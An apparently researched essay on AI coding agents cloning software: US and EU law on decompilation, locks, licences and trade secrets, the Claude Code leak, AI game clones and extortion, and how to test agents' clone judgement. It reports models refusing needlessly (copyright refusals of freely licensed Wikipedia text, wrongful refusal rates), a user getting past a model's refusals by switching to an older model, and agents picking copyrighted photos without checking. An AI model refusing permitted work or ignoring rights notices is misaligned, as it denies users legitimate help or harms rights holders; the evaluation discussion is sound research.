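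The clearest difference from the console cases is whether copying was necessary. Machine code is hard for people to read, so Accolade's engineers had to copy it to find out what the console required. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that at the June hearing, the judges stressed that Ross's staff could have read the public opinions. Ross replied that the law requires a legitimate purpose, not strict necessity, and that a startup is short of time. One judge said that this "sounds very commercial". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross had about ten million free opinions to work from, and quotes the court's conclusion: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

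The court also gave weight to Ross's purpose, which was to help lawyers find relevant law, just as Westlaw does. But purpose alone can't distinguish the cases, because Connectix's customers also wanted to do what Sony's customers did. The more important difference is that Connectix wanted the functions behind Sony's code, which were free to copy, while Ross used Westlaw's editorial choices about which points mattered and how to word them, which copyright protects.

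A company suing over a decompiled clone would probably cite both parts of the ruling. The clone has the same purpose as the original, and because agents can now rebuild many programs without seeing their code, the user will find it harder to argue that decompiling was the only way. The user could answer with the passage in *Connectix* about inefficient methods. But Connectix's engineers had to copy the BIOS whichever method they chose. If an agent could learn the same thing from the running program without decompiling it, the user's reason for copying looks more like Ross's.

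The ruling comes from the Third Circuit, which covers only Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Ross has since asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" throughout, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

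### Locks

Some programs are encrypted or check for a valid key before they run. Guadamuz reports that people already use AI to remove such protections. An agent with a decompiler might remove them as a routine step, without treating this as a separate legal question. It is a separate question in the United States, because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act can forbid removing the protection even if the copying itself would be fair use.

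Section 1201(f), the exception for interoperability, allows someone who has lawfully obtained the right to use a program to bypass its lock for the sole purpose of identifying the elements that an independently created program needs to work with it. The information must not already be readily available to them, and their analysis must not infringe copyright. They may build a tool to do this and share the tool or the findings with others, but only for the same purpose and only if doing so breaks no other law.

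The exception didn't help in the BnetD case, *Davidson v. Jung* (2005). Blizzard sold games such as *StarCraft* and ran Battle.net, a free service for owners to play against each other. The service checked each game's key and rejected pirated copies. Volunteers who were unhappy with the service studied how the games communicated with it, then wrote a free replacement called BnetD. Only Blizzard had the information needed to tell valid keys from false ones, so BnetD let everyone in. A federal appeals court held that the volunteers had bypassed Blizzard's key check and that section 1201(f) did not protect them, because BnetD let people play pirated copies.

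Critics of the decision argue that the volunteers had written an independent program to work with games that people had bought, which is what the interoperability exception is for. One can reasonably fault the court for counting other people's piracy as part of the volunteers' own infringement. Still, an agent should take the ruling seriously. If a replacement for a hosted service leaves out the check for paying customers, the exception may not apply, even if the user's reasons are innocent.

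The European rule on software locks is narrower. It applies mainly to people who distribute tools whose sole purpose is to remove a lock, or who hold them for commercial purposes.

### Terms that forbid reverse engineering

A licence can forbid something that copyright law allows, and US courts have usually enforced such terms between the parties. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for CADKEY, a computer-aided design program, under a licence that prohibited reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, studied the add-on and released a product with similar features. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld an award to Bowers of about $3.8 million for breach of contract. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented on this point because he thought a company should not be able to remove the public's fair use rights by printing a notice on every box, since the buyer can't negotiate and the effect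 is much the same as changing the law.

Dyk's argument is persuasive as policy, and in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988) the appeals court in New Orleans had refused to enforce a similar ban based on a Louisiana statute. But *Bowers* has had more influence, and the BnetD court also enforced Blizzard's ban on reverse engineering.

World Programming's conduct was lawful in England but led to a judgment against it in the United States. SAS sued it in North Carolina over the same Learning Edition. World Programming argued that the ban on "reverse engineering" covered only decompilation, which it had not done. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit disagreed, giving the phrase its ordinary meaning, which includes analysing a product to learn how it works in order to make something similar. The jury had awarded about $26 million, and state law tripled this to $79 million because World Programming had also obtained the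 software deceptively. When SAS tried to collect in England, the High Court refused to enforce the judgment, partly because doing so would defeat the Software Directive.

An agent therefore needs to read the exact wording of the terms. In request 4, Tallybook's terms forbid decompilation, so observing the program would not break them. If they forbade all reverse engineering, a US customer who had an agent test the program systematically might be in breach, while a customer in France would have a right to run the same tests. Article 8 of the Directive voids contract terms only where they conflict with specific rights, including the rights to observe a program and to decompile it for interoperability. In the EU, a ban on building a competing product is void to the extent that it conflicts with these rights, but the Directive does not clearly void the rest of the ban.

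People who never accepted a product's terms can still face legal trouble if they use someone else's access. Thomson Reuters sued Ross for interfering with its contracts as well as for copyright infringement. Brinsa reports that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with a law firm's credentials after hearing that this would violate the terms, and that one employee had posed as a solo lawyer to ask about an account. The judges said that if good faith matters in fair use at all, this conduct counted against Ross. An agent with a web browser can quickly open a trial account, but it should not use an invented name or hide that the user is a competitor.

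### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of confidence as improper ways to get a secret. It expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery from that category. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly allows people to take apart and test a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

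A company can misappropriate a trade secret without seeing any source code. Appian and Pegasystems both sell software for building business applications. Starting in 2012, Pegasystems paid a contractor to demonstrate Appian's software to its staff. The contractor had access to the software through other work, and Pegasystems' staff called him a "spy" in internal messages. Pegasystems argued that the features he showed weren't secret because Appian showed them to its own customers. In 2022 a Virginia jury awarded Appian $2.04 billion.

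In July 2024 the state's Court of Appeals set the award aside and ordered a new trial. It found enough evidence of misappropriation for a jury to consider, but ruled that the trial judge had made errors, including on damages. The judge had told the jury that once Appian proved Pegasystems' total sales, Pegasystems had to show which sales were unrelated to the secrets. In January 2026 the Virginia Supreme Court appears to have upheld the order for a new trial. The $2 billion figure is therefore a poor guide to what such a claim is worth. But the case suggests that watching a program run can be unlawful if the access came from someone who had no right to give it.

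Plaintiffs in trade secret cases often struggle most to prove what the defendant knew. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit over employees who had moved to OpenAI, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. The user in request 5 removes this difficulty by telling the agent where the code came from.

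A complaint filed in New York in November 2026 describes a similar conversation. Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, accuses a former senior engineer of taking confidential information to a rival startup, Rumor. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports that the engineer allegedly planned the move with Claude, on an account Dorsia paid for, and ignored warnings that he would be "toast" if he took the information with him.

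If these allegations are true, Claude gave good advice that did not change what the engineer did. A warning was reasonable because planning to change jobs is legal and Claude could not control what he copied. A warning would not be enough in request 5, where the agent itself would be using the stolen code. The case also shows that a conversation with Claude can become evidence, especially if it was on the employer's account.

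### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in a routine update, because a line was missing from a configuration file. No one stole the code or breached a confidence. *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (Gregg and Koustenis, 2026) explains that the roughly 512,000 lines were the program that surrounds the Claude model and assigns tasks, edits files and delivers answers, not the model itself. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the release, and programmers quickly copied it to GitHub, a website for sharing code.

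Anthropic responded by sending takedown notices against direct copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Jenkins (2026) reports in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that GitHub temporarily disabled 8,100 repositories, so the number in the title probably refers to repositories, not notices. In 2025, GitHub received 2,661 such notices, which affected 47,288 repositories. Many of the 8,100 repositories were legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had intentionally published. Within hours, the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it.

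By then people were already rewriting the program. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's Codex to recreate its main structure in Python overnight and published the result as Claw-Code. It received more than 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub in a day. Jin called it a clean-room rewrite, but Gregg and Koustenis point out that the same AI system read the leaked source and wrote the new version, whereas a clean-room rewrite keeps those two roles separate. Anthropic had not sued over Claw-Code by early April, and the project was still online at the end of that month.

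The Python rewrite's survival on GitHub doesn't show that it was lawful. GitHub acts on a notice without deciding whether the work infringes, and Anthropic aimed its notices at exact copies. A translation into Python can still infringe, and no court has ruled on a rewrite that an AI system made from leaked code. Anthropic might have trouble proving its own copyright, though, because US copyright requires a human author and about 90% of Claude Code was reportedly written with Claude Code.

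Trade secret law may still apply to a leak like this. The US statute covers people who use a secret that they know, or have reason to know, reached them by accident or mistake. But information stops being secret once enough people have it, and Gregg and Koustenis write that the outcome would depend on how well the owner had protected the code and how fast it reacted. An agent can't resolve this while the user waits, so it should leave leaked code alone, even if the file is easy to find, and offer to work from the product's public behaviour and documentation. The same applies when the code belongs to the agent's own provider.

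### Requests 1, 4 and 5 under both legal systems

The table assumes that the users in requests 1 and 4 have lawful copies of Tallybook and that its terms forbid decompilation.

| Request | United States | European Union | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read Tallybook's files | Studying the files is lawful. Decompiling the part that reads them is probably fair use but may breach the licence. | Studying the files is lawful. Article 6 allows decompiling the part that reads them if nothing else works. | Accept, and decompile only as a last resort |
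| 4. Rebuild Tallybook from decompiled code | Fair use is doubtful if observation would be enough. The user breaches the licence. | Article 6 does not cover it, because a replacement is not interoperability. The ban on decompilation holds. | Decline to decompile, and offer to rebuild from the running program |
| 5. Rebuild Tallybook from stolen source code | Probably copyright infringement and misappropriation, and possibly a crime | Unlawful under both copyright and trade secret law | Decline, and leave the file unopened |

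For request 1, the agent should first look for an export command or a published description of the format. If Tallybook is a hosted service, EU customers can also rely on the Data Act, which since September 2025 has given them a right to take their data when they change cloud providers. If none of these helps, the agent can save a file, change one invoice from £100 to £200, save a second copy and compare the two files. It will be able to work out most simple formats with a few dozen experiments like this.

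Encrypted files are harder. The records belong to the user, who can presumably give permission to unlock them. But if the key is hidden inside Tallybook and the agent has to break a lock on the program to get it, a US user needs the exception in section 1201(f). Request 1 fits it well, because its sole purpose is to let another program read the files.

In request 4, the user may have chosen decompilation only because it seemed like the obvious method. The agent can ask what they can't learn by running the program. If they need to know how Tallybook stores a date, part of the job is the same as request 1, and decompiling a small piece may be justified in the EU. If they only want the whole program sooner, convenience is a weak justification, as *Ross* shows.

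In request 5, the agent can still offer to build an ordinary invoicing program, but the user's memory is also a source of information about Tallybook. Former employees may use their general skill and experience anywhere, though they may not dictate the secret formula that Tallybook uses to predict which customers will pay late. The agent should therefore take features from the public manual and decline details that only an insider would know.

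### What an agent can check and what it must ask

Before it studies an existing product, an agent can find out a good deal without bothering the user:

- whether the product has an export command, a published file format or an official programming interface
- what the licence in the installer or on the website forbids, word for word
- whether code in the user's folder has another company's copyright notice, a "confidential" label, or the names of internal servers
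- whether the part of the program it wants to read is encrypted
- whether an experiment on the running program would answer the question
- which files and websites it has already used, according to its log

Other facts are known only to the user, and the agent has to ask for them:

- how they got the program or the code
- which country they are in, and whether they or their employer signed a separate contract with the maker
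- whether they have worked for the maker or promised to keep its information confidential
- whether they want to exchange data with the product or replace it

The agent should ask where its information came from only when the answer would change what it does. It doesn't need to ask a shop owner who describes an invoicing program from memory, but if someone uploads a folder of source code without explanation, it should at least ask where the code came from.

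Sometimes the agent will discover the problem only after opening a file, for example when it finds Tallybook's confidentiality notice at the top. It should stop reading, tell the user what it found, and list any work that already draws on the file. It should not delete the file or the log, because destroying evidence can be more serious than having read the file. If the user still wants the program, a new session without access to the file can start again from permitted sources.

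## Whether cheap cloning harms the people who make software

A clone built from permitted sources, with its own name and screens, can still take most of Tallybook's customers. The law has long allowed this, but the rules date from when a clone took a skilled team months. If an agent needs only days, Tallybook's maker may never earn back what it spent learning what customers wanted, and the next such program may not get written.

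Nobody seems to have measured yet how agent-built clones affect sales of the originals. The nearest evidence comes from copied mobile apps, a court ruling that weakened software copyright in the 1990s, and game studios that changed their plans in October 2026.

### Lower prices and shorter leads

The economic case for cloning starts with price. If Tallybook costs £30 a month, a shop owner who would pay only £10 goes without it, and a £10 clone serves that person while harming nobody. A clone also helps existing customers, especially those tied to Tallybook by their records and habits, because without one its maker can raise the price and still keep them. Project DISCO, a technology industry group's blog, identifies the same concern behind *Google v. Oracle*.

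The case against cloning starts with the cost of design, which the copyist doesn't pay. But copying used to be expensive too. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in industries such as chemicals, drugs and electronics. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. The $251 rebuild of gotree suggests that, for some software, the imitator's share of the innovator's cost is now close to zero.

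Suppose Tallybook cost £300,000 to create and earns £25,000 a month after running costs, so its maker would break even in a year. Now suppose a clone cuts those earnings to £10,000 a month. The maker breaks even after 21 months if the clone arrives six months after launch, and after 30 months if it arrives on launch day. If the clone instead cuts earnings to £2,500 a month, breaking even takes 66 or 120 months, which may be longer than the product lasts. The maker's head start matters, but in this example it matters less than how many customers stay once the clone exists. Customers may stay for support, for a name they trust, or because the clone is unreliable, as PhotoCraft still is.

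Agents also reduce the work of writing original software, but they save more effort on programming than on the search for a good design, which took up much of the fourteen months spent making *Threes*. Someone copying a product can skip that search, so small products built on one clever idea are the most exposed to cloning.

Imitation can also encourage invention. Bessen and Maskin, in *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* (2009), model an industry in which each improvement builds on the last and different firms have different ideas. An innovator in such an industry can be better off with imitators, because it can build on their improvements. The model fits spreadsheets and invoicing programs fairly well, but not somebody who copies a demo, changes the art and adds nothing.

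### Copycat apps

*Copycats vs. Original Mobile Apps* (Wang, Li and Singh, 2018) examines 10,100 action games that 5,141 developers released in Apple's App Store over five years. The researchers used software to group games with similar text and images, treat the first release in each group as the original, and classify the copycats as deceptive or non-deceptive. They then estimated how each kind of copycat affected demand for the original.

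Good copycats that didn't deceive anyone reduced demand for the original, while poor, deceptive ones increased it, perhaps by working as free advertising. Overall, copycats had no statistically significant effect on demand, but this doesn't show that they did no harm, because gains for some originals could have offset large losses for others. Originals fell from 90% of monthly releases to 45% over the period, but total releases grew from 50 a month to more than 400, so the number of new originals each month rose about fourfold.

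Request 2 asks for a good clone with its own name and design, which is the kind that hurt originals the most and the kind the law most clearly allows. A bad imitation under a confusing name might even increase Tallybook's sales, though it would still cheat the people who bought the imitation. If agents mainly make honest clones better, the average effect of clones on originals could turn negative.

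A later study, *The Spillover Effects of Copycat Apps and App Platform Governance* (2023), found that copycats significantly reduced demand for existing apps on average. It studied several Android app stores in China, where the same app faces different competitors in different stores. This helps separate the effect of copying from the tendency of successful apps to attract more copies, which can make copying look harmless. Copycats were more common outside games, so the result may be the better guide to office software.

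Both studies used data from before coding agents could build whole products. In 2026, game developers feared clones that came out before the games they copied. The App Store study provides no evidence about these clones, because its method would label them as the originals.

### Software firms after *Lotus v. Borland*

Software companies suddenly lost some of their protection against clones when the courts let Borland copy the Lotus menus. Lerner and Zhu (2005), in *What is the Impact of Software Patent Shifts?*, used this change to study what companies do when copyright gets weaker. They identified the kinds of software whose makers' share prices moved most in the days around the three main rulings, and called the companies in those markets "interface firms". They compared these with other software companies before and after the change, using data on 15,207 firms from 1990 to 2002.

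Patenting was rising everywhere, so the researchers needed to compare interface firms with other firms. The average firm in the sample filed 1.34 patent applications in 1993 and 1994 together, and 2.78 in the next two years. Interface firms increased their filings by more than the others, which suggests they turned to patents to replace the copyright protection they had lost.

Lerner and Zhu found little sign of damage. Interface firms did significantly worse than the rest on only two measures, sales growth in 1996 and employment growth in 1998, and the researchers had no ready explanation for either. Heavier patenting was associated with faster growth in sales and product lines, and research spending did not appear to fall.

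This is the best evidence that the industry can cope with more freedom to copy, but Lerner and Zhu call their division of the firms "somewhat crude" and note that the spread of the internet may have affected the two groups differently. The interface firms include both companies that feared copying and companies that wanted to copy, because a share price move in either direction qualified a firm for the group. Gains for the companies that wanted to copy could therefore hide losses for those that feared it.

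More importantly, the ruling changed what rivals could legally copy, but not how much work copying took. Borland still had to write a whole spreadsheet program. The patents that interface firms relied on instead have also been harder to get and defend since *Alice v. CLS Bank*.

### Open-source projects

Open-source projects already let people copy their code, but agents can still threaten their income by drawing readers away from the documentation that leads them to paid products. In January 2026 Adam Wathan of Tailwind Labs, which gives away a popular toolkit for styling web pages, announced that the company had laid off three-quarters of its engineers after revenue fell by close to 80%. The company sells ready-made page components, and most buyers had discovered them while reading the toolkit's documentation. Visits to the documentation were down about 40% since early 2023, although the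 toolkit was more popular than ever. Wathan blamed AI, since programmers who ask an agent don't need to open the documentation.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), by Koren, Békés and colleagues, turns this into an economic model. Agents make open-source code easier to use, but they also reduce the direct contact with users that earns many maintainers money or reputation. If maintainers depend entirely on that contact, fewer of them share their work, and the loss can outweigh the gain in productivity. The title overstates the result, which doesn't cover projects funded by grants or maintained by companies' own staff.

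Moody, in Techdirt, worries that if anyone can have an agent rewrite copyleft code and release it on other terms, people will have less reason to add their improvements to the shared version. He also quotes a more hopeful programmer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who expects volunteers to get ten times as much out of a weekend's work. Moody gives no figures on income.

None of this measures the effect of clones, because Tailwind lost readers rather than users and no rival copied it. One company's account also isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as customers having already bought everything they wanted. But it shows that a software maker can lose most of its income while its product gains users, a loss that a study of downloads would miss.

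### Withdrawn demos and threats in autumn 2026

The clearest case of an AI clone of an unfinished game began in March 2026, when the developer Freya Holmér posted a 50-second clip of a *Tetris*-like game in which the whole board rotates. Within days, several AI-written versions appeared. Charlie Greenman confirmed to 404 Media that he had copied the game, and said that his version took several prompts and about a day, and that "no one was interested" in it. Holmér is still working on the game, but said the experience discouraged her from posting about her work.

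Other developers became more secretive in October, around Steam Next Fest, a festival of free demos on Valve's Steam store. Alliance Arts cancelled the demo of *Drunken Goddess Reflux* that it had planned for 19 October. One reason the company gave in its notice was that people could quickly produce imitations "using AI or other tools" before the launch (Parreno, 2026, *A Game Studio Has Cancelled Their Steam Demo*).

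On the same day, the Spanish studio Digital Sun called off a public test of *ReVamp* in favour of a smaller one on its Discord server. VGC's *ReVamp developer cancels public playtest in case AI users reverse engineer it* (2026) quotes the studio's explanation that a large public build "felt like too big a risk" after recent reports that people had copied unfinished games and released the copies first. The quoted statement doesn't mention AI, but journalists did. Walker (2026), in *AI Cloning Threatens To End Public Playtests For Video Games*, wrote of "Claude clones", and PC Gamer's *Moonlighter studio won't host a public playtest of its next game* linked the decision to a wave of clones after the release of Opus 5.5. Digital Sun probably did have AI cloning in mind, but it did not report that anyone had copied *ReVamp*. The public test was also more postponed than cancelled, since the studio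 hoped to hold it around January.

YNOT, a team of two sisters in South Korea, took down the demo of their cooking game *Spookitchen* on 20 October after receiving a message that somebody was using AI to copy the whole game, as ずんこ。 (2026) reports in *AI模倣作が登場の疑惑でレストラン経営シム注目作もデモ版配信停止*. The claim that AI was involved comes from that message, and no clone appears to have surfaced. YNOT called the withdrawal "only a temporary measure, not a fundamental solution", according to Output Lag's *Valve won't ban AI-made games* (2026).

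Some developers also received threats. The studio behind *Iron Pilgrim* reported on 30 September that somebody had demanded $200 for not releasing an AI-made copy of the game, and GRYOnline.pl's *Autor klona zażądał 200 dolarów za niewydawanie podróbki na Steamie* reports that the developer did not intend to pay. The makers of *Circusar* reported a similar demand two days later. In mid-October Takashi Mochibe, who is making the strategy game *Dragon's Chronicles*, published an email that gave him 24 hours to hand over $200 in Steam items. The sender promised a video of the finished clone as proof but didn't attach one, and Mochibe concluded that the email was probably spam sent to developers at random. 稲川 (2026), in *「200ドル相当を払わなければクローンゲームを先に公開する」*, reports that he replied by offering to buy the clone for $200 if it was more fun than his own game.

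The emails are real, but the clones may not be. A blackmailer doesn't need to build anything as long as developers believe that an agent could do it overnight. Output Lag found no studio that had reported paying. Mochibe even benefited: the number of people adding his game to their Steam wishlists rose by 38,400% in a day, according to いわし (2026), in *ウィッシュリスト前日比+38,400%！AIクローンゲームで脅迫された日本のインディーSRPG開発者がむしろ宣伝になったと報告*. (That could mean a rise from one person to 385.)

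People can do similar damage by hand. In August a video of a game about finding a needle in a haystack went viral, and at least eight games with similar names followed. Grayson (2026), in *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos*, describes one of them, *Needle In A Haystack*, as essentially a handmade copy of the unreleased original. The copy's developers then accused another imitator of stealing their code, possibly with AI's help.

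None of these reports includes a figure for lost sales. The harm they document is that developers hid their work. This hurts small studios, which use demos to let people know their games exist and to learn what to fix before people pay for them. Fear alone was enough to cause this harm, so it would continue even if most of the threats were bluffs.

### What the stores do about copies

At an event in South Korea on 27 October, a developer asked Valve what protection Steam offered against such threats. Tom Giardino, who works on Steam's business side, said he had not heard of them. He thought extortion was mainly a matter for investigators but asked developers to report cases to Valve as well. He would not restrict AI-made games. He recommended that developers defend against copies by adding features and personality instead of "relying on a single mechanic that someone can easily copy", as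 GamesRadar+'s *Valve says devs can fight AI clones on Steam* reports.

His advice suits a long strategy game like Mochibe's. It is less useful to Holmér, whose game consists of a single mechanic, or to a studio if someone copies its demo and publishes first.

Steam's design gives developers some indirect protection from clones. Giardino's colleague Marc Wilkinson said that a game becomes more visible when people buy and play it, so a clone that nobody wants should get little exposure. But Next Fest shows demos almost at random for its first two days, and Wilkinson accepted that this gives poor games some exposure. Valve also charges $100 to list a game, which is little for one clone but adds up for someone who publishes hundreds.

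The stores' written rules do more to prevent confusion between products than to prevent imitation. Steam forbids publishers from uploading material they have no rights to, and removes games after valid copyright complaints. Apple tells developers in its review guidelines not to copy a popular app with minor changes to its name or interface. Google Play bans apps that impersonate others. A clone with new code, art and name can often comply with all of these rules, though Apple's reviewers have wide discretion.

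Stores enforce their rules unevenly, even in easy cases. The maker of the horror game *The Backrooms 1998* told 404 Media that a stolen version on sale still contained his own family videos. The stores removed it and seem to have banned the publisher, but some of that publisher's games later returned under other names. The stores also earn a share of every clone sale. Nintendo now at least ranks its best-sellers by revenue instead of downloads, which pushes very cheap imitations down the list.

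Stores still have information that an agent lacks. They can compare two finished games, check who published first, and see whether an account has a history of copying. But an agent can decline before the copy exists.

### Whether one provider's refusal changes anything

A provider that tells its agent to decline may only send the user to another model. Walled Culture expects restrictions to push people towards downloadable open-weight models, and considers the Chinese ones so capable that users would lose little. Some users may not even need to change providers. The same article quotes Tom's Hardware on Jarred Walton, a former staff member who was checking software he was developing when Opus 5.5 began to refuse. He switched to Opus 4.8, an older model from the same company, and carried on.

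The argument that a refused user will switch to another model is strongest for determined copyists. A company that expects to make thousands of dollars from a clone will spend an afternoon setting up another model, which it can rent online without buying hardware. Refusal also doesn't stop a blackmailer who never meant to build the clone.

Many copyists are not determined, though. Greenman spent a day on a game he said he could not care less about, and someone like him might give up after a refusal or accept an original game instead. No one has published figures on how many do. Researchers could get a rough idea by asking refused users what they did next, or by checking whether fewer new clones appeared after Anthropic's game rule took effect.

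A user who switches to an open-weight model may still lose time, because the best ones are some months behind. A three-month delay makes little difference to Tallybook's maker, since Tallybook may sell for ten years. But for the studio in request 6, whose game is not out yet, three months could be its entire lead over the clone. If the studio releases the game in that time, players will see the original first.

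If copyists can easily switch to another model, so can people whom the agent wrongly refused, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of a strict rule. But a professional cloner knows which models to try, while a shop owner who wants to stop paying for Tallybook may believe the agent and give up. A broad rule could therefore mostly stop people the agent should have helped.

The other reply is that people answer for what they do themselves, even if someone else would have done it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist offered a job developing weapons he thinks are wrong, which a keener chemist will take if he declines. Williams thought it still mattered that George would be the one doing the work, and that judging only by outcomes leaves this out. Also, if every provider reasoned that the others would help anyway, none would refuse, even though several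 refusals together could make copying noticeably harder.

This reply works only if the act is wrong to begin with. It gives a provider good reason to refuse request 5 even if ten other models would open the stolen file, because using the file wrongs Tallybook's maker whoever does it. But it can't show that request 2 is wrong, because taking customers with a better or cheaper program is ordinary competition. A provider that wants to forbid that would need evidence that cheap clones stop people from making new software, and none of these studies provides it.

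## How an agent's judgement could be checked

A provider that has decided which clones its agent should build still has to check whether the agent follows that decision. The agent can misjudge a request even when it has all the facts, go ahead without asking for a fact it needs, or accept a legitimate request and then copy from a source it shouldn't use. Each failure needs its own test, because an agent that sorts requests well may still download the original's source code while building the clone.

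Nobody appears to have published a test of how agents judge requests to clone software, and the nearest existing test is about photographs. Epoch AI's MirrorCode measures whether an agent can rebuild a program, but none of its tasks gives the agent a reason to decline.

### Agents choosing pictures

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave agents three commercial jobs: picking the main image for a web page, a design for a T-shirt or cap, and illustrations for an investor pitch. The agents chose from 200 photographs, half public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service and half from a commercial stock library. The researchers matched each public-domain photograph with a commercial one of similar content and quality, and left out any with visible watermarks. An agent could reliably tell the two kinds apart only by opening the file's copyright notice.

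When the request didn't mention copyright, the 11 models picked a commercial photograph in 38 to 50% of runs, compared with about 50% expected from picking at random. When the request told them to respect intellectual property, the rate fell to between 10 and 25%, so the models could check but often didn't. People without legal training picked a commercial photograph 36% of the time on the plain request, about as often as the best models, but almost never did after the reminder.

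The researchers also read 100 failed runs. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25 more, it opened the notice and went ahead anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user must have the rights to anything in the project folder. An agent that made the same assumption in request 5 would start work on Tallybook's stolen source code.

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the design is worth copying. A test needs some requests that don't mention the law, because even telling the agents not to worry about licences made the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models more careful than the plain request did, perhaps by bringing the subject up.

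Clone requests are harder to judge than photographs, since no single notice settles whether the agent should help.

### Pairs of requests that differ in one fact

A tester can find out whether an agent notices a fact by making the same request twice and changing only that fact. Suppose a user asks the agent to rebuild a named puzzle game from the copy on their computer, and the folder contains the game's publishing contract. The contract names the user as the game's owner in the first version and somebody else in the second. Under Anthropic's rule about games, the agent should accept the first request and decline the second. The game, the wording and the length are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference in the agent's answers.

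Several recent studies of refusals use pairs like this. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) keeps the same event or institution in both prompts and changes what the user wants, for instance from an explanation to advocacy. Adding such pairs to a model's training data sharply reduced its needless refusals of borderline prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used a model to write its pairs, with instructions to make the smallest edits that change the cause of the refusal.

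Unpaired tests can miss many errors in judgement. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 30 harmless questions, such as how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, to look for needless copyright refusals. This would catch a model that refuses even ordinary requests, but an agent could answer all 30 and still refuse everyone who mentions Tallybook.

The acceptable request in a pair also shouldn't be obviously acceptable. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refused harmless prompts that stated a protective purpose, but refused about 18 to 20% of harmless prompts that lacked such a statement and shared sensitive words with their harmful partners. Real users seldom begin by explaining that their request is lawful, so the users in a clone test shouldn't either.

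### Scoring 100 pairs

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of requests. Every request names a product, and in each pair the agent should build one clone and decline the other. An agent that refuses whenever it sees a product's name gets 100 of the 200 requests right but no complete pair, because it refuses both requests in every pair.

Two error rates show what kind of mistakes an agent makes. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of proper requests it declines, and the wrongful help rate is the share of improper requests it accepts. The table compares the agent that refuses every request naming a product with a better agent, and includes two simple strategies for reference.

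| Agent | Requests right (of 200) | Wrongful refusals (of 100) | Wrongful help (of 100) | Pairs right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every named product | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | about 100 | about 50 | about 50 | about 25 |
| Better agent | 168 | 12 | 20 | 70 |

The better agent has a wrongful refusal rate of 12% and a wrongful help rate of 20%. It refused both requests in 10 pairs and accepted both in 18. In two more pairs, it refused the request it should have accepted and accepted the one it should have refused. In the 28 pairs where it treated both requests the same way, the fact that should have decided its answer made no difference. The provider can look at which facts these were. If the deciding fact in most of the 18 pairs was a confusing name, the agent probably needs clearer guidance about trademarks.

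A hundred pairs give only a rough score. If an agent gets 70 right, its true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 78%, so another agent that gets 75 right isn't clearly better. Agents also vary from run to run, so a tester should repeat each request several times.

It can be hard to say what counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals when measuring needless ones. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that only cite a missing tool. An agent that declines to rebuild Tallybook because it can't find the program hasn't made a judgement about clones.

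The reason an agent gives may also be wrong. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models sometimes cited copyright when they refused to repeat text from Wikipedia, which anyone may copy under its licence. Some models in the study failed to do the task without openly refusing. A clone test should therefore run the finished program, in case the agent agreed to the job but delivered something useless.

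### Where the right answers come from

Court rulings are an obvious source of test cases, because a judge has already heard both sides. But models have read about the famous rulings and may remember who won. A tester can therefore change all the names and a fact that decided the case. For example, a fictional company could copy the rules of a falling-block game but use different shapes and a board of 8 by 15 squares. A model that recognises *Tetris v. Xio* and repeats the result will get this case wrong.

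But no court has ruled on the altered version, so the new answer is most reliable where the judge explained what would have changed the outcome, as Wolfson did in the *Tetris* case. Judges also decide whether a finished program infringes, not whether an agent should have accepted the job.

A panel of lawyers can label requests that no court has considered. The tester then needs to know how far the lawyers agree beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa measures this for two people:

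κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two lawyers label the 200 requests separately and agree on 160, or 80%. If each labels half of them "build", they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. If each lawyer says "build" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11. *Tool Mediation* used a different statistic, AC1, because its main judge labelled 75 to 100% of the responses as refusals. A paired test mostly avoids the problem, since about half of its requests should get each label.

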